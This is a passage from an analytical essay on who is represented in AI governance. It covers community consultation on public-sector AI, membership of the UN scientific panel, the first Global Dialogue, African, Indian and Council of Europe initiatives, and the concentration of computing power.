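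Amsterdam's Participation Council also included representatives of interest groups and met the Smart Check team several times, yet it could not stop the pilot. Te Hiku, by contrast, had the authority to hold back a release. It also had technical staff, its own data and a goal it shared with the engineers, whereas the Participation Council opposed the whole project. Two cases are too few to tell which difference mattered most. A developer could learn more by giving several community organisations and several randomly chosen panels the same model with known faults, then counting how many faults each found.

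Organisations may also misrepresent the people they speak for. Members who have time for meetings may be better off than those who don't, and a national disability organisation may know little about a rare condition. Random selection avoids some of these problems but may leave out small groups. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a randomly chosen panel of 15 has a 74% chance of including none of its members. Reserved seats, as on Amsterdam's new advisory council, include such groups more reliably.

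Consultation also takes time that small organisations may not have. If 500 Canadian organisations each asked the same national disability group about two AI systems a year, the group would receive about four requests every working day. The 12 industry practitioners and other experts interviewed for *Going Public* (Groves and colleagues, 2023) described participation as expensive for commercial AI labs and worried about exploiting the people involved. Paying the organisations consulted, as Canada's standard requires for testing, would let them hire staff. However, an organisation that depends on a developer's fees may find it harder to tell that developer to stop.

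## Who is represented in international AI governance

Te Hiku Media could hold back a faulty model because it had built the model itself. Most governments lack that control because the AI their citizens use comes mainly from American and Chinese companies, so these governments' influence over it depends partly on international agreements. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General, covers participation in seven initiatives outside the UN, including the AI principles of the OECD and the G20 and the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI safety summit. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none.

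| UN regional group | Countries | Had joined none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 (89%) |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 44 (81%) |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 (4%) |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |

The table counts countries regardless of population, and the populous countries of China, India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria had each joined at least one of the seven initiatives. It also leaves out UN agreements such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which all UNESCO members had adopted. Still, most African governments had not taken part in any of the seven.

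The advisory body proposed a scientific panel and a dialogue open to every country. It also proposed a global fund to reduce inequalities between developed and developing nations, according to Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue*. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue, but not the fund.

### A panel of 40 experts

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years and do not represent their governments. Under the founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the Secretary-General had to hold an open call and recommend a list of members for the Assembly to appoint. The list had to balance regions and genders, with no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over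 140 countries applied, and the panel has 19 women and 21 men from all five UN regions. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has 40 members. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists two each from Germany and the United States, so at least 155 of the 193 UN member states have no national on the panel. Nationality is also only a rough guide to whose circumstances a member knows best. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) lists Adji Bousso Dieng under Senegal and Alvitta Ottley under Saint Kitts and Nevis, though both have made their academic careers in the United States. Four of the 40 members hold their main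 posts at big American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

The panel's job is to review existing research in an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. It can also publish shorter briefs on single topics. It cannot make rules, and its work does not cover military AI.

The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions; the other 72 member states recorded no vote. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The United States called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. It also complained about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, the news outlet Inquirer reported. The Secretary-General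 answered that three UN bodies had independently reviewed the candidates.

Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that they had asked that governments give the AI panel some guidance and have a bigger part in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. On the UN's climate panel, governments help choose the questions and approve the summaries, and an assessment takes six or seven years. The AI panel can report every year because it skips those steps, but a government that thinks it is studying the wrong problems can do little beyond objecting.

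The preliminary report of the UN Scientific Panel on AI, published in July 2026, discusses inequality between countries. According to the summary in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the divide between countries comes from unequal capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as from unequal access. But *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) objects that the panel's report gives far more space to advanced models and catastrophic risk than to the structural inequalities of systems already in use. Dignum served on the advisory body whose report led to the panel, so the objection does not come from an opponent of the UN. Still, it is a judgement about emphasis, and panel members from poorer countries may sincerely think that catastrophic risk matters most for them too. If the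 criticism is right, balanced membership was not enough to make the panel put disparities first.

The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a United Nations press release (2026). By November 2026, the panel had started publishing shorter briefs. One planned topic is how effective existing AI governance is, which bears directly on whether oversight and participation help.

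### The first Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which has no power to regulate, is an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The resolution gives it the aim of closing digital divides "between and within countries" and lists human rights and human oversight among its topics.

The first meeting of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, counted more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports 4,200 participants and nearly 170 states. By either count, more than 20 UN members seem to have sent nobody, although Tanner and colleagues describe all 193 as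 sitting at the same table.

The resolution set aside no money for travel. It asks the UN to support the panel and the dialogue "within existing resources", and encourages governments, companies and foundations to help people from developing countries attend, as long as they make their contributions public. A poor country therefore has to pay for its own delegation or find a donor. Attendance totals do not show how many delegates relied on donors, or whether a delegation included a technical expert or only a diplomat already posted to Geneva.

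The organisers had collected over 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. EJIL: Talk! found that in Geneva the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay did refer to human rights law in their statements. Uruguay had spoken for the Group of 77 at the Assembly in February, yet the bloc's statement left out some of Uruguay's priorities. The United States sent a White House adviser, who stressed economic growth and the adoption of AI.

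The co-chairs published an 18-page summary in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists its four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI holds promise for development if countries weigh it against the risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
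- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, need attention throughout a system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to meet.

None of these commits a government to act by a set date. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, had asked for financing and measurable progress in its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Civil society groups called the meeting a welcome beginning and wanted the second one to be more inclusive, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*.

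That second meeting will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. In October 2026 the Assembly's president appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to chair it, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. Their task is harder than their predecessors' because they must get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The first co-chairs noted that countries still disagree about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The dialogue has no mandate to meet again after New York, but a UN review in September 2027 may decide whether it and the panel continue.

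### An African strategy, a summit in India and a European treaty

African governments have also tried to agree on their own approach. In July 2024 the African Union's executive council endorsed a non-binding Continental AI Strategy, which calls for AI suited to African languages and needs, investment in data, skills and computing, and protection against bias and other harms. Its first phase, for 2025 and 2026, was for setting up governing bodies, writing national strategies and raising money. Kenya launched a national strategy in March 2025, though it might have done so without the continental one, and a summit in Kigali the next month announced plans for an Africa AI Fund with a target of $60 billion.

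In February 2026 India hosted the fourth in the series of AI summits that began in Britain, and the first in a developing country. Eighty-eight countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed its New Delhi declaration. Only 28 countries and the European Union had signed the British declaration in 2023. The Indian summit gave more attention to access, with a charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI and plans to share useful applications. But all of this is voluntary, so a country that endorses it has no duty to share computing power or models, which presumably made it easier to sign.

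The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, wrote a binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention. It opened for signature in September 2024. Seven member states signed on the first day, along with Israel, the United States and the European Union, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. Signing signals only an intention to join. The treaty takes effect three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them Council of Europe members.

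Article 10 requires parties to ensure that AI respects equality and the ban on discrimination, and to take measures against existing inequalities. Article 19 requires them to "seek to ensure" that important questions about AI receive public discussion and consultation, as appropriate, which is weaker than a duty to consult the people a particular system affects. The treaty covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but each party decides whether to apply it directly to other companies or deal with them another way.

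Eleven countries outside the Council of Europe helped write its convention on AI, and none was African. At first, only countries that took part in the drafting could sign it. Others must wait until it is in force and then be invited to join. An African government could eventually join, but it would be accepting a text it had no part in writing.

### What a seat does not provide

Formal equality at the UN may change little when computing power is so concentrated. By the panel's figures, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves roughly 10% for everyone else. A government without computing power can't train a large model or easily test one for faults in its own languages. Governments also need people who know how to do both. Regulators without training in AI, like those the health developers described,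 would have trouble challenging a company's account of its own product.

Access to a model can also depend on a foreign government. In June 2026 an American export-control order made Anthropic switch off two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. Tucker and colleagues write that the suspension lasted 18 days and that the government imposed and reversed it at its own discretion. A hospital in Nairobi that had built a tool like AI Consult on one of these models would have lost the tool for over two weeks, and Kenya's place in the Global Dialogue would have given it no say in the decision. Models whose weights anyone can download reduce this risk. Some firms have turned to Chinese models because American ones are harder to get or too expensive.

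Money also matters inside the UN bodies. The panel's named funders are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund created with technology wealth. Tucker and colleagues say this isn't evidence of undue influence, but criticise the panel for not publishing the amounts and conditions of this funding or its members' individual interests.

Companies, meanwhile, take part in several international forums. France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others to the June 2026 summit of the G7, a group of rich democracies. In July the UN's telecommunications agency launched a commission of about 44 people, including leaders of countries such as Rwanda, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. An African president may gain more from an hour with the head of a chip company than from a speech in Geneva.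 But the executives can turn down any request, and a president who hopes for investment has a reason not to press them about discrimination.

Governments have some power over companies through their laws and purchases. A small country's threat to ban a product is unlikely to worry its maker, but a common rule across the African Union would affect a market of about 1.5 billion people. This is a practical reason for regional strategies, provided that members turn them into rules.

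### Legitimacy against leverage

Supporters of universal bodies argue that a few rich countries have no right to make rules for everyone, and that rules made without the people they affect will miss important harms. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the UN's advantage is that it brings all countries together on formally equal terms. In an expert discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, some participants called Geneva the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South, broadly the world's poorer countries, to shape AI governance.

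Others at the same discussion found the dialogue abstract and doubted that the UN would achieve much without cooperation between the United States and China. The Center on International Cooperation concedes that the forum's inclusiveness makes it legitimate but also makes agreement harder. Before the UN created these bodies, a group of mostly British academics warned in *Responsible AI Governance* that universal agreement could take several years, if it came at all (Kiden, Stahl and colleagues, 2024). They also observed that industry dominated consultations on AI, so companies might still provide most of the input to a slow process open to all.

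Smaller groups' speed is less of an advantage because they have not used it well. The G7 updated the Hiroshima process, its reporting framework for AI developers, in May 2026, but its leaders' statements a month later did not mention it. China has gathered 29 countries into a new World AI Cooperation Organization, with no Western members and few African ones. Participants in the expert discussion thought it was more about appearances than clear commitments. Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, has 24 signatories but no public roadmap.

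I think universal bodies are better suited to setting an agenda than to controlling companies. A country whose main language AI handles badly can raise the problem in a universal forum and find others that share it. But getting a developer to fix it takes money, a large market or the support of a government with power over the developer, and the most powerful of these governments currently rejects the UN's role.

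### Whether wider representation narrows disparities

Nobody has yet shown that including more countries in international AI governance reduces any disparity. The UN bodies are too new to test fairly, since the panel began work only in February 2026 and the dialogue has met once. Governments would also have to agree on measures, write them into law and enforce them before a company or a caseworker handling benefit claims did anything differently.

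South Africa and India show that a government can take part in international AI governance and still fail poor people at home. Both belong to the G20, which endorsed principles of fairness and non-discrimination in AI in 2019, so neither is among the 118 countries outside the seven initiatives. Yet automated checks in both countries kept eligible people from receiving grants or subsidised food. Claimants, activists and their lawyers exposed these errors.

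Gaps between countries are a more natural target for international bodies, and some are easy to measure. The panel could update the 75% and 15% shares of computing power each year and add figures for Africa and low-income countries. Without those added figures, new data centres in Europe or the Gulf could raise the rest of the world's share above 10%, which would look like progress even for countries that had gained nothing.
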